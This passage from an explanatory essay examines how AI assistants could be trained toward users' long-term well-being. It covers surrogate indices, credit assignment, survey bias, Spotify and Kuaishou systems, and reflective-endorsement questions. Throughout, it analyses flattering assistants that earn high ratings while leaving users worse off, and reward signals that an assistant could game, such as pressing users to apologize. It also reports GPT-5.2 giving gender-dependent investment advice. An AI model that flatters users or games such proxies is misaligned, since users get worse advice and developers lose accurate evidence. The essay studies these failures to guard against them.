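In a five-day study of relationship advice, Akbulut and colleagues compared two kinds of personalization with none. One chatbot received a summary of a survey the participant had filled in, another received summaries of earlier chats, and a third received neither. The groups didn't detectably differ in how much they regretted their decisions or the information they had shared. Regret is one of the delayed outcomes that Anderson and colleagues want assistants to optimize.

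However, the study was too small to settle the question. The researchers planned for 380 people per group, enough to detect an effect of 0.30 standard deviations, but got about 330. The estimated increases in regret were smaller, at 0.13 with the survey and 0.08 with the chat summaries. Detecting an effect of 0.13 would take about 930 people per group.

Kirk and colleagues studied more people for longer and also found no effect of personalization on emotional or social health. Relationship-seeking behavior had no detectable effect on emotional health either (0.00 standard deviations, interval −0.05 to 0.05).

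### What would a model learn from a null result?

If two versions of an assistant leave people equally well off, any difference between their users' later well-being scores comes from chance or from who the users were. A reward model trained on those scores would still find patterns in them. For example, if people with serious debts tend to ask about bankruptcy and to report low well-being, the reward model could learn to score any answer that mentions bankruptcy low. The assistant might then stop mentioning it to people who need to consider it. Comparing answers to the same question reduces this risk, but if neither answer affects well-being, the reward model learns only noise.

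The average effect can also be zero when some people benefit and others are harmed. The similar rates of decline across groups in the UK trial are some evidence against hidden serious harm, but they don't rule out smaller effects that cancel out.

Null results are more informative as a check on harm. Given the interval Kirk and colleagues report, relationship-seeking behavior is unlikely to have lowered average emotional health by more than about 0.05 standard deviations over four weeks. For training, a narrower outcome would probably work better. If someone asks how to make up with a friend, the advice should affect whether the two are speaking again more than it affects a score that also reflects sleep, work and physical health.

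### Which conversation deserves the credit?

Even when the outcome is clear, a developer has to decide which of many conversations contributed to it, which is called the credit-assignment problem. *Improving Reward-Based Hindsight Credit Assignment* (Ramesh, He and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with a standard test called the umbrella problem. A person decides in the morning whether to carry an umbrella, many unrelated things happen, and then it rains in the afternoon.

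In their version, an agent takes 50 steps, but only its first choice matters. The right choice adds 0.02 to the reward at the end and the wrong one subtracts 0.02. Every step before the last also adds 0.12 or subtracts 0.08 at random. These random rewards have a combined standard deviation of about 0.7, so the right choice improves the total by just 0.06 standard deviations (0.04/0.7). By the sample-size formula, a learner given only the totals would need nearly 5,000 runs with each choice to tell them apart reliably. The problem is similar when a user chats with an assistant every day for a year and gets one important piece of career advice in January.

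The most common methods give more credit to actions that come shortly before the result. If credit falls by 5% per step, the first of 50 actions gets about 8% as much as the last. If a user mentions her promotion right after asking for a recipe, the recipe would get more credit than any career advice she received earlier.

Hindsight credit assignment instead uses a model to estimate the probability that the assistant gave a particular answer, given the result. Dividing this by the probability of that answer before the result is known measures how relevant the answer was to the result. Suppose the assistant gives each of the two pieces of advice, which work 70% and 50% of the time, half the time. Overall, 60% of people succeed, and 58% of them had the better advice (0.35/0.60). Dividing 58% by 50% gives a ratio of 1.17 for the better advice, and the same calculation gives 0.83 for the worse.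 Multiplying these ratios by the overall success rate recovers the original 70% and 50%. For the recipe, the ratio is 1 because people who got promoted were no more likely than others to have received it, so training does not favor it over any other recipe.

Ramesh and colleagues prove that the training updates of R-HCA, their version of this method, never have higher variance than those of an earlier method, COCOA, if the problem has only one step or the reward comes only at the end. In a test with two options, the variance was 0.11 for R-HCA and 5.99 for COCOA. The proof assumes a perfect hindsight model, and COCOA can have the lower variance in some other problems. Standard methods were still preferable when informative feedback came soon after the action.

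Slow feedback also makes the hindsight model harder to train. The model has to predict the assistant's own behavior, so its correct answers change whenever the assistant does, and developers usually train it only on recent data. If results take six months to arrive, they all come from an earlier version of the assistant. A randomized trial can attribute a result without a hindsight model, but only to the one change it tests.

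### Who answers the follow-up?

The researchers in the UK trial raised the pay from £12 to £18 an hour for the follow-up, and about 95% of participants completed it. Akbulut and colleagues paid $20 an hour plus a bonus, and about 10% of those who finished the first session dropped out before the end. An AI company should expect far fewer replies from ordinary users, who rarely even tap a heart to give feedback.

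A low response rate does more damage when people's likelihood of responding depends on how the advice turned out. Suppose 1,000 people follow advice from version A of an assistant and another 1,000 follow advice from version B. Most of the disappointed users of version B stop using the product, so they never see the survey.

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| People with a good result | 700 | 600 |
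| Replies from people with a good result | 140 (20%) | 120 (20%) |
| Replies from people with a bad result | 60 (20%) | 20 (5%) |
| Favorable share of replies | 70% | 86% |

The worse version looks better, and sending more surveys would only make the developer more confident in the wrong answer. If 20% of users reply and 80% of the replies are favorable, the true share of satisfied users could be from 16% to 96%, depending on what the others would have said. If 95% reply, with the same share favorable, the range narrows to 76% to 81%.

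The best remedy is to choose a random sample of users and pay them enough that nearly all of them answer. At £18 an hour, a 15-minute survey costs £4.50 per person, or £14,400 for the 3,200 people needed to detect an effect of 0.1 standard deviations. A large AI company could easily afford this, and it would get better evidence than from an unpaid survey of millions.

### What does the link to later life cost in privacy?

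To match an outcome to the AI's advice, a developer has to store the conversation, a way to reach the user and eventually a record of what happened to her. For career advice, that could mean keeping a private conversation for a year or more. BITE reduces the privacy risk by asking permission for one stretch of browsing at a time. In the UK trial, the researchers kept all chat records inside their own secured system and told participants so before they consented. Akbulut and colleagues let participants choose at the end to have all their data permanently deleted.

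Features that make later outcomes easier to trace, such as memory, can also put more private information at risk. In an exploratory analysis, Akbulut and colleagues found that the rate at which people revealed personal information grew faster when their chatbot remembered earlier sessions than when it had no memory. Yet the people whose chatbot had memory did not describe their conversations as more intimate, so they may not have noticed they were sharing more.

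According to Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026), Claude's memory is on by default for individual plans but leaves out sensitive topics such as health or beliefs unless the user chooses to include them. A developer who applied the same rule to follow-ups on advice would have little evidence about health advice, where mistakes can do serious damage. Users who opted in might also differ from those who didn't, which would bring back the problem of selective replies.

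How much privacy users lose depends on how precisely the developer wants to trace outcomes to what the assistant said. A developer comparing two versions of an assistant needs only each person's survey answers and a label for the version they used, so it can delete the conversations. It has to keep them if it wants to find out which sentence led someone to leave her job.

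## Can an early signal stand in for a late outcome?

A developer who doesn't want to wait a year for results, or store private conversations for that long, can try to predict the results from an earlier measurement, called a surrogate. Cancer researchers do this when they judge a drug by whether tumors shrink instead of waiting to see how long patients live. A surrogate works only if treatments that improve it also improve the late outcome. A user's early satisfaction can fail this test, because flattery can raise it without making the advice any better.

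### How a surrogate index works

*The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) combines several early measurements into one prediction of the late outcome. The method needs two datasets. The first covers past cases and includes both the early measurements and the late outcome. The second comes from a new experiment that ends before the late outcome can be measured, so it includes only the early measurements and who got which treatment.

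Write S for the early measurements, X for what researchers knew about each person beforehand, and Y for the late outcome. The surrogate index is the average late outcome among similar past cases:

index(s, x) = average of Y among past cases with S = s and X = x

The researchers then calculate the index for everyone in the new experiment. If they assigned the treatments at random, the estimate is

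long-term effect = average index with the new treatment − average index with the old one

The estimate is correct under three assumptions. The first, unconfoundedness, is that the groups in the experiment differ only by chance once we account for X, which random assignment ensures. The second, surrogacy, is that once we know a person's early measurements, knowing her treatment doesn't help us predict her late outcome, so the treatment's whole effect must pass through those measurements. The third, comparability, is that the early measurements predict the late outcome in the new experiment just as they did in the past cases. We can't test these assumptions with these two data sets, because they include nobody whose treatment and late outcome are both known.

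Athey and colleagues tried the method on a job-training program for welfare recipients in California. In Riverside, the program raised employment by an average of 6.4 percentage points over nine years. The team set aside the later Riverside data and used three other sites to learn how early employment, earnings and welfare payments predicted long-term employment. They then applied the index to Riverside's early data.

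| Early data used | Effect on employment so far | Nine-year effect predicted by the index |
|---|---|---|
| 1 quarter | 4.9 points | 1.1 points |
| 3 quarters | 10.4 points | 4.2 points |
| 6 quarters | 11.7 points | 6.1 points |
| 12 quarters | 10.8 points | 6.5 points |

The program helped most in its early years, so assuming that the effect of the first six quarters would last would have given nearly twice the true figure. The index came within 0.3 points of it. But the index's estimate depended heavily on the surrogacy assumption. Without it, the same six quarters of data would have been compatible with anything from an 18.6-point fall in employment to a 12.4-point rise.

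### How flattery breaks the prediction

Suppose a developer wants to know whether people who ask for advice after a quarrel will be on good terms with their friend six months later. It follows up with users of an honest assistant and finds that 70% of those who gave the chat five stars had made up with their friend, compared with 40% of those who gave fewer. The ratings predicted the outcome because satisfied users were more likely to follow the assistant's advice to apologize. 80% of the five-star users apologized, compared with 20% of the others. Of the people who apologized, 80% made up with their friend, compared with 30% of those who didn't.

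The developer now tests a flattering assistant that tells people they were right. More of them give five stars, but fewer apologize.

| | Honest assistant | Flattering assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Users who give five stars | 50% | 80% |
| Users who apologize within a week | 50% | 40% |
| Reconciliations predicted from ratings | 55% | 64% |
| Reconciliations predicted from apologies | 55% | 50% |
| Actual reconciliations | 55% | 50% |

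An index based on ratings puts the flattering assistant nine points ahead when it is really five points behind, and a larger sample would not correct the error. Ratings fail as a surrogate because the flattering assistant changes whether people apologize, and the ratings don't capture this. A five-star rating used to suggest that the user had found advice she would act on, but now it often suggests that she enjoyed hearing she was right.

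This example is made up, but in a three-week experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues found a similar split between users' ratings of the flattering chatbot and their satisfaction with their social lives.

An index based on apologies ranks the two assistants correctly, because in this example apologies account for the whole effect. Athey and colleagues recommend using several early measurements for this reason. In their example, a company predicts purchases from clicks on its advertisements. The prediction works for informative advertisements but fails for clickbait, which attracts clicks from people with no interest in the product. Adding the time people spend on the website would probably reduce the error.

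More measurements help a developer evaluate a finished assistant, but training an assistant on the index can make the index unreliable again. An assistant rewarded for early apologies could learn to press users to apologize when they had done nothing wrong. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) describes how this can happen at technology companies. A team might find that activity on day 7 predicts activity on day 60, then start sending notifications every seven days. Activity on day 7 goes up, but it no longer predicts activity on day 60 as it did before.

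Ratings can also mislead even when the advice doesn't flatter the user. Easygoing people may both give higher ratings and make up with their friends more easily, in which case ratings would predict reconciliation without influencing it. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains that such a hidden common cause makes surrogates overstate long-term effects. It can even lead to a "surrogate paradox", in which a change raises short-term engagement but lowers long-term retention. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) extends Athey and colleagues' method to cases with hidden common causes.

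### How often do early and late results disagree?

Large online platforms run thousands of experiments a year, most of them too short to measure the outcomes the platforms care about. Sigerson and colleagues report on a workshop where 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities compared their experience. Most thought that a change rarely looks good early and turns out badly, or the reverse. In an analysis of 200 Netflix experiments, for example, the decision after two weeks matched the decision after two months 95% of the time.

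The experts agreed on some exceptions, including changes to the quality of content. Facebook switched off some of the ranking rules that hold back low-quality posts, such as clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month, these users were more active by most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than other users. When YouTube demoted videos it classified as "trashy" or tabloid-style, watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and risen above that of a comparison group.

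Flattery is probably more like clickbait than like a typical change to Netflix, so the 95% figure is a poor guide to how well early ratings would predict the effects of advice. Flattery may also be harder to detect than clickbait, because someone who is wrongly told that a quarrel was her friend's fault may never blame the chatbot. The late outcomes in these experiments are mostly measures of activity or revenue, so even a two-year test could miss harm to users who keep coming back.

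A short test can also get the direction of an effect right but its size badly wrong. On social media, changes to ranking take about a month to reach half of their eventual effect on how many people visit each day. If the effect builds along a simple exponential curve, a one-week test would pick up only about 15% of the eventual effect.

The experts preferred to learn surrogates from past experiments rather than ordinary user records, where hidden common causes are hard to rule out. But this requires at least as many long experiments as the index has early measurements. A developer who combined ten early measurements of an assistant would need at least ten long trials, and few companies have that many of the same kind. Companies also tend to stop experiments early when the results look very bad, so they have less evidence on how well surrogates predict harm.

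Noise can make a useless surrogate look good. Suppose a company runs 100 experiments in which neither version has any effect. In some of them, chance puts more enthusiastic users in one group, which then scores higher both early and late. Across the 100 experiments, early differences will seem to predict late ones. The company can avoid this by randomly splitting each experiment's users in half and comparing the early results of one half with the late results of the other, because chance differences between the groups in one half don't carry over to the other.

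Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nothing replaces a well-run long-term experiment, but that even a few such experiments can show whether a surrogate works. For advice, the most useful experiment would randomly assign people to more and less flattering versions of an assistant and follow them for months. The developer could then see which early signals still predicted the outcome when the amount of flattery changed.

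### What Spotify did

Spotify, the audio streaming service, uses predicted long-term listening to recommend podcasts to hundreds of millions of people. The company introduced this approach in *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term* (2023). It ranks shows by

score = chance that the user tries the show × days she is expected to listen over the next 60 days if she does

Suppose 10% of users try one show and listen on three days, while 5% try another and listen on ten. The first scores 0.3 and the second 0.5, so Spotify would rank the second higher even though half as many people try it.

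Spotify has to wait 60 days to find out how much people listen to a new show. *Impatient Bandits* (Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues, 2025) avoids most of this wait by also learning from listening records that don't yet cover 60 days. Its model first learns from older shows how early listening relates to later listening. It starts with a typical estimate for each new show, then adjusts the estimate and narrows its uncertainty as listening data comes in. After learning from 200 older shows, the model made fairly accurate predictions for other shows from ten days of data.

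The researchers also ran simulations based on real listening records. An algorithm that relied on one early signal, whether people came back to a show the day after discovering it, never learned to pick the best shows reliably. The algorithm that learned from partial records did almost as well as one that had all 60 days of data immediately. But without what it had learned from older shows, it did about as badly as an algorithm that waited 60 days for results.

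Spotify then ran a two-month A/B test. Both versions aimed for 60-day listening, but only one could learn from people who had discovered a show within the past 60 days. For recently released shows, each recommendation from that version led to over 50% more days of listening. Across all shows, the increase was 7%, although users tried slightly fewer new shows per recommendation. A company that counted only how many shows people tried would have kept the worse version. Since both versions had the same goal, the test measured the benefit of learning faster, not the benefit of choosing a long-term goal.

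*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) comes closer to measuring that benefit, in a study of which subscribers a company should target. Choosing them to maximize revenue over the first one to six months did not detectably improve on the company's existing policy. A policy based on a surrogate index for 18-month revenue performed about as well as one based on actual 18-month revenue, but the comparison was imprecise.

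Spotify's early signal works well partly because listening in the first week counts toward the 60-day total. By contrast, a star rating is not part of a reconciliation. The closest equivalent for advice would be to track the outcome as it develops, for example by asking a user each week whether they are still following an exercise plan. A developer would first need complete records from many earlier users, because Spotify's method had little advantage without them. The developer would also need a better goal than continued use, which can reflect dependence as well as benefit.

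### Predicting what people would answer in a survey

Other platforms ask some people whether they are satisfied and train a model to predict how everyone else would answer. In 2017, Arab News reported that YouTube had begun using a large, ongoing user survey to find and promote the videos that people would rank among the best they had watched recently. *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction* (Christakopoulou et al., 2025) describes a system that trains two neural networks together. One predicts how satisfied each user would be with an item. The other chooses what to recommend, and its reward includes the predicted satisfaction. The paper reports promising results from live experiments on a large platform.

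*Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) gives more detail about a system at the Chinese short-video company Kuaishou. While a video plays, the app sometimes asks, "Are you satisfied with this video?" The question appears in only about 0.5% of views, and fewer than 2% of those lead to a response, so the company gets fewer than one answer per 10,000 views. To keep data on clicks and watch time from outweighing these answers, Li and colleagues give the survey its own set of trainable parameters. They then use a version of DPO to move the main ranking toward the videos that satisfied people.

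Li and colleagues tested the system for seven days in two parts of the app. Satisfied answers rose by 0.9% in one and 0.5% in the other, dissatisfied answers fell by 0.7% and 1.1%, and watch time rose by about 0.5% in both. These small gains suggest that a company can learn something from very rare survey answers. But the question appears during the video, because the researchers wanted to capture the viewer's experience in the moment, so it measures immediate approval.

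An assistant's developer could use the same technique by asking a small share of users a month later whether they regretted following the advice, then training a model to predict everyone else's answer from their chats. The prediction would be a surrogate index whose late outcome is the user's delayed judgment, and flattery could make it fail in the same way. If most of the satisfied users in the training data had received good advice, the model might learn that users who sound warm and grateful rarely regret following it. It would then give high scores to a flattering assistant, whose users also sound warm and grateful.

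### What have developers of assistants said?

In an August 2025 post, OpenAI promised to improve how it measures long-term usefulness. Besides tracking return visits, it said it cares whether users leave having done what they came for, and that less time in ChatGPT is often a sign of success. Time spent can be hard to interpret, since a user who leaves after two minutes may have solved her problem or given up. The post gives no figures on how well any of these early signals predicts what happens to users later.

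OpenAI also worked with more than 90 physicians in over 30 countries to write rubrics, or lists of criteria, for evaluating long and complex conversations. A rubric is a surrogate based on expertise, and unlike with a star rating, a reply doesn't score well just for pleasing the user. But the physicians could still be wrong about what helps, and only following up with users would show whether those with high-scoring conversations do better.

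Anthropic has described its methods in more detail in Sharma and colleagues' study of Claude conversations, but the study relied on transcripts and didn't measure how users' lives went afterwards.

Anderson and colleagues say developers could measure several late outcomes with questionnaires psychologists have already validated. They point out that people get used to improvements in their lives, so an early lift in mood may not last. This makes mood right after a chat a doubtful surrogate for well-being. To show that some other early signal works, a developer could repeat the Netflix analysis with versions of an assistant and report how often the version that scored better on the signal was also the one whose users were better off months later.

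### Predicting outcomes from economic theory

The outcome of financial advice may be 40 years away, but economists have models of how saving and investing affect a person's later life. *AI Financial Advice* (Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues, 2026) uses one to calculate what would happen to people who followed a chatbot's advice throughout their lives. Like RLHS, it simulates the outcome, but with equations fitted to US data on pay, unemployment, investment returns and taxes instead of a language model.

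The researchers had 1,000 US adults write a prompt describing their finances and asking for advice on spending and investing. Each simulated person starts work at 22. Every year, the researchers pick a prompt from an adult of similar age, income and employment status, and replace its figures with the simulated person's own. GPT-5.2, OpenAI's leading model at the time, writes the advice and then converts it into amounts to spend, save and invest. The economic model calculates the person's wealth and income for the next year, and the process repeats until the person dies, at 89 at the latest.

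The advice was mostly sensible and would have moved most of the survey's respondents closer to what economic theory recommends. Almost everyone over 30 would have had substantial savings, and more than 99% of people would have invested in the stock market, mainly through diversified funds. The advice also had weaknesses that would be hard to spot in a single reply. People who lost their jobs cut their spending too sharply even when they had savings, and retired people spent too little of their wealth. When the researchers replaced the respondents' prompts with a more detailed one that referred to economic theory, spending became steadier. Results with Google's Gemini 3 Flash were similar.

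The simulation also shows how small differences in advice add up. People who followed the advice given in response to men's prompts had about 5% more wealth at retirement than those who followed the advice given in response to women's. One reason is that GPT-5.2 recommended putting less into stocks when a woman had written the prompt. By adding a randomly chosen gender to prompts that didn't mention one, the researchers estimated that two thirds of this difference in investment advice came from what men and women wrote, and one third from GPT-5.2 answering the same question differently depending on gender. No user could have noticed this by rating her own conversation, even years later.

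Because nobody rates the advice, a chatbot can't improve its results in this simulation by sounding reassuring. Choukhmane and colleagues acknowledge that a chatbot might have told people what they wanted to hear, but they found the advice broadly sound. Each simulated person asks only one question a year and never argues with the answer, so the study doesn't test whether a chatbot gives way when a user insists on buying cryptocurrency. It also assumes that people follow the advice exactly.

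Choukhmane and colleagues evaluated existing AI models and did not train one. A developer could use the simulated results as a reward for financial advice, but the assistant would then also learn the economic model's assumptions. More wealth at retirement isn't always better, for instance, if it comes from taking more risk than a person wants. The economic model also has everyone retire at 65, so the assistant would learn to plan for that age even when a user intends to stop work at 55 to look after her parents.

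## Can people be asked in advance what they would endorse on reflection?

Even without an economic model, a developer can learn that a user hopes to stop work at 55 to look after her parents. The developer can show her two savings plans and ask which one she expects to be glad she chose ten years from now. This is the easiest alternative to immediate approval, because only the question changes and she can answer it as quickly as she could give a thumbs-up.

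The wording depends on who is judging. A developer might use questions like these:

| Who answers | Question |
|---|---|
| A user comparing two replies | "Which of these would you be glad to have followed six months from now?" |
| A user rating one reply | "A year from now, how likely are you to wish you had received different advice?" |
| A paid rater | "Suppose the person follows each reply for several months. Which would do them more good?" |
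| A model acting as judge | "What is this person trying to achieve, and what don't they know? Which reply would they choose if they knew it?" |

Training uses these answers the same way it uses ordinary preferences. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot why a man she is dating has stopped answering her messages. Reply A says he is probably busy, and reply B suggests asking him directly. Of 100 raters, 70 choose A when asked which reply they like, but only 45 choose A when asked which reply she would be glad to have received six months later. The Bradley-Terry rule converts these choices into differences between the replies' scores. The last column assumes that the chatbot originally gave each reply half the time and that β, the penalty for moving away from its earlier behavior, is 0.5.

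| Question used for training | Score of A minus score of B | Share of A after training |
|---|---|---|
| Which do you like? | 0.85 | 84% |
| Both, with equal weight | 0.32 | 66% |
| Which would she be glad of in six months? | −0.20 | 40% |

A developer who mixed the two signals would have to give the second question about 81% of the weight before training stopped favoring A. A strong immediate preference easily outweighs a slight reflective one, so adding a reflective question to an existing training signal may change very little.

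### Which desire should count?

In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave one reason for asking a different question. People have first-order desires, such as wanting a drug, and second-order desires about which desires to have. Frankfurt's unwilling addict craves the drug but wants not to act on the craving. Similarly, the woman may want to hear that the man is busy and also wish she cared more about finding out the truth. Her immediate rating probably records only the first desire.

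Frankfurt's addict, however, wants the drug and wants not to want it at the same time, and next month he may still be glad that someone supplied him. Asking a person about six months from now therefore reveals her second-order desires only if time gives her some distance from what she craves today.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) model a related conflict in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*. In their model, a user scrolling through content has an impulsive system, which takes the next item if it is tempting enough, and a reflective system, which considers whether the item is worth her time. A platform that observes only her behavior can't tell whether she stays because the content is valuable or because it is hard to stop. Maximizing engagement can therefore make her worse off. A survey question is a way to ask for her reflective judgment, but she may still answer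 impulsively, especially if the survey appears while she is enjoying an AI's reply.

### Does a different question get a different answer?

*When AI Gives Advice* describes the most direct comparison. The researchers recruited 161 people through Prolific whose jobs involved giving advice, such as teachers, counselors and personal trainers. They call them experts but note that the term may not strictly apply. Each rater read two posts from a Reddit forum on self-discipline. Every post came with four unlabeled replies: the most upvoted comment, another popular comment, and one each from GPT-4o and GPT-5.

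The raters scored each reply on six qualities, including how effective it was likely to be and whether it seemed aimed more at pleasing the person than at giving objective guidance. They then ranked the four replies from best to worst overall. Finally, they imagined the person following each reply consistently over the next few months and ranked the replies again, this time by long-term benefit.

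Both AI models ranked well above the Reddit comments on both questions, with a larger lead on long-term benefit. GPT-4o ranked above GPT-5 on the long-term question, but the difference was not statistically significant (p was about .08). GPT-4o also scored slightly higher on nearly all the individual qualities, though raters thought it a little more eager to please. There was therefore no sign that asking about long-term benefit lowered the more flattering model's ranking.

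A second study found a clearer change in the ranking. An AI model edited GPT-4o's replies and the top Reddit comments, either on its own or using suggestions from the first study's raters, and another 49 raters judged the four versions. The Reddit comments edited without suggestions ranked first overall but third for long-term benefit, behind both versions of GPT-4o's replies. The researchers report no significance test for this reversal. Length may also have influenced the rankings, because editing without suggestions lengthened the average Reddit comment from 113 words to 317. The Reddit comments edited with suggestions averaged 120 words and ranked last on both questions.

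Every rater answered the long-term question second. Some may have changed their rankings only because being asked again made them think they should. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* also asked the same participants both questions. Randomly assigning each rater only one of the questions would avoid this problem.

Another weakness is that the researchers told raters to imagine the person following the advice consistently. This favors demanding plans that most people would abandon within a week, although raters were also told to consider motivation. The forum was also not a hard test for flattery, because the people posting there already recognized that they needed to change. Comfort and long-term benefit conflict more sharply when, for example, someone wants to hear that she was right to skip a friend's birthday.

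Most importantly, the researchers did not measure whether anyone's life improved. Even if a new question reliably changes the ranking, they would need to measure outcomes to know whether the new ranking is better.

A single question may not prompt much reflection. *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (2024) cites consumer research in which people reported their preferences more accurately after being prompted to reflect on them. That project and *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) use conversations with a language model to help people work out what they value, so that developers can train or judge AI systems by it. The reasoning is that people often don't have ready preferences about unfamiliar situations and form them by reflecting. If so, whoever leads the conversation can influence the result. Developers should at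 least avoid having an assistant guide the reflection that determines its own score.

### What do Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models?

Both companies now include some form of reflective endorsement in the documents that describe how their models should behave. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic uses in training, applies it to reliance on Claude, which is acceptable if the person "would endorse [it] on reflection". Someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, but the situation is different if she has said she wants to improve her skills. If a person relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give it while showing that it cares about her having other sources of support.

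Askell and colleagues also want Claude to give weight to a user's long-term flourishing and not just her immediate interests. To avoid imposing its own idea of a good life, Claude can draw on what people have generally learned about being a good presence in someone's life. For example, Askell and colleagues write that people see flattery and fostering isolation as corrosive, and moralizing as disrespectful.

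OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the corresponding document for its models, on October 29, 2026. OpenAI explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need to understand human intentions and values in situations their instructions don't cover. One of the new version's five core values is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarizes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

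*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the passage on reflection, in which OpenAI warns against a model that optimizes for immediate approval and against one that privately decides what someone "really" wants. The model should consider how the user might respond to relevant information or more time to think. For example, it can point out that she might regret sending an angry email. But it should not treat its prediction of what she will eventually decide as a decision she has already made.

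This warning also applies to training. A user can disagree with a chatbot that tells her she may regret an email, and send it anyway. But if a developer trains the chatbot on predictions of what users would endorse, those predictions affect which advice she gets, and she cannot overrule them.

Mowshowitz criticizes many of the new examples for having obvious answers that don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. The angry email seems easy because most people have regretted sending one. It is much harder to predict whether someone who wants to leave a secure job to write a novel would endorse that choice on reflection.

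These passages give the models a standard to apply with their own judgment, but they don't describe measuring whether users endorse the result. A basic check on reliance would be fairly cheap. Anthropic could ask a random sample of frequent users whether they are content with how much they depend on Claude, and whether there is anything they wish they had learned to do themselves.

### A mode that people choose

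In a 2026 position paper, Anderson and colleagues propose an opt-in mode that would let users decide whether the assistant takes a longer view. They point out that people trust good mentors and therapists partly because they are willing to say unwelcome things. Users who turned the mode on could choose a role for the assistant. A "concierge" carries out requests, a "collaborator" thinks a problem through with the user, and a "coach" challenges the user when it matters.

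They argue that a new interface would not be enough, because training for approval would keep making the coach more likely to agree with users. They suggest three training signals, each taking more work than the last. The first scores single replies for features that psychologists associate with well-being, such as helping someone tolerate uncertainty or consider another person's perspective. This needs no follow-up, but researchers would first have to check that the features predict outcomes that matter. The second uses a model to predict from part of a conversation how things will turn out. The third involves following up with people and preferring the conversations that ended in less regret or greater clarity.

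A prediction model can spread one late result over many turns through a technique called potential-based shaping. After each turn, the assistant earns

bonus = γ × prediction after the turn − prediction before the turn

Suppose γ is 1 and the predicted chance that the user will have no regrets starts at 50%, falls to 40% after one turn, and rises to 70% after the next. The bonuses are −0.10 and +0.30. When the real result arrives, the developer subtracts the last prediction, 0.70, and adds a reward for the result. The bonuses and the subtraction total −0.50, and would do so whatever the later predictions were. They therefore help the assistant learn which turns mattered without changing which strategy earns the most. Anderson and colleagues point out that shaping helps to assign credit but doesn't settle what the long-term goal should be.

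Choosing that goal could be criticized as paternalistic. Optimizing for well-being requires a view of what is good for people, which is contested, and a coach's pushback could become coercive. Anderson and colleagues reply that users would choose the mode, see a brief reason for any pushback based on their own goals or the evidence, and be free to overrule the assistant or leave the mode. They concede that defaults, labels and interface design can still steer people, and they want these audited too.

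This reply deals well with coercion but less well with the choice of values. A user who selects "coach" has agreed to be challenged, but the company decides what the coach's training rewards. If the training rewards considering other people's perspectives, the coach may keep raising a former partner's point of view with someone who has good reasons to stop thinking about him. Anderson and colleagues want companies to disclose what each mode optimizes for, but this would help users only if the disclosure were specific enough to reveal such a tendency.

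It is also unclear who would choose the coach. *When AI Gives Advice* reports an exploratory survey in which 148 undergraduates ranked a coach, a friend and an ordinary assistant such as ChatGPT as chatbots they might ask for advice on a personal problem. Only a minority chose the coach, whatever their level of trust in AI. In the three-week experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, more than half of those who had tried the flattering, neutral and challenging versions chose the flattering one. An opt-in mode may therefore mostly attract people who already want candor, and miss many of those whom flattery harms.

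For people who do choose it, the mode has an advantage over asking them to reflect on a particular reply. They can decide in a calm moment that they want honest advice, before the assistant has said anything comforting about their problem.

### The answer is still a forecast

If the woman reads both replies and then says which she would be glad of in six months, her answer depends partly on what reply A has just told her. Suppose she would eventually rate the results as follows, on a scale from −10 to 10:

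| What she does | If he is interested | If he isn't |
|---|---|---|
| Waits, because he is "probably just busy" | 10 | −10 |
| Asks him directly | 6 | 4 |

Before reading the replies, she thinks there is a 60% chance that he is interested. At that estimate, waiting has an expected value of 2 and asking 5.2, so she would expect to be glad of reply B. But if reply A raises her estimate to 80%, the values become 6 for waiting and 5.6 for asking, so she would expect to be glad of reply A, even though nothing about the man has changed. Her answer is still a foresight value, but one that focuses on a later date.

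People also mispredict their feelings when they know exactly what will happen. Research on this is called affective forecasting. In *Immune Neglect* (1998), Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues asked assistant professors how happy they would be in the years after being denied tenure. The professors expected to be unhappier than people who had been denied tenure were. Gilbert and colleagues argue that people underestimate how well they will cope because they don't foresee how they will reinterpret a disappointment.

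If the woman makes this mistake about rejection, she might rate asking a man who isn't interested at −2 instead of 4. She would then prefer waiting whenever she thought the chance that he was interested was above 67%, compared with 78% if she forecast her feelings correctly. She may also exaggerate how bad she would feel after months of waiting in vain, which would push her toward asking. An error of the same size in both forecasts would cancel out, because the Bradley-Terry rule uses only the difference between the two scores. Uneven errors do affect training, and they are likely when one reply involves an immediate, easily imagined pain and the other a vague loss later on.

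People also misjudge how much regret they will feel. In *Looking Forward to Looking Backward* (2004), Gilbert, Morewedge and colleagues found that passengers who had just missed a train reported less regret than other people expected to feel when they imagined narrowly missing one. Training on anticipated regret could therefore make a chatbot too cautious.

Other researchers think the size of these errors depends partly on how psychologists measure them. Levine, Lench and colleagues (2012) argue in *Accuracy and Artifact* that many studies ask people to predict their feelings about an event but later ask how they feel in general. When both questions concerned the event, people's forecasts were considerably more accurate. Wilson and Gilbert, who developed much of the original theory, maintain that the bias is real. Either way, a developer who wants to check users' forecasts should ask about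 the advice in the same words both times.

People can be wrong even about what drives their choices today. *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026) compares the reasons people gave for wanting AI help with the choices they made. They ranked urgency as the most important factor, but it had almost no correlation with their choices, while the effort a task required had a correlation of about 0.6. In surveys after the task, 66% of responses mentioned urgency, compared with 20% of the reasons people gave at the moment of choosing. The study covers only writing tasks and didn't measure what people endorsed later, but it suggests caution about training on what people say they generally want, such as "advice that challenges me".

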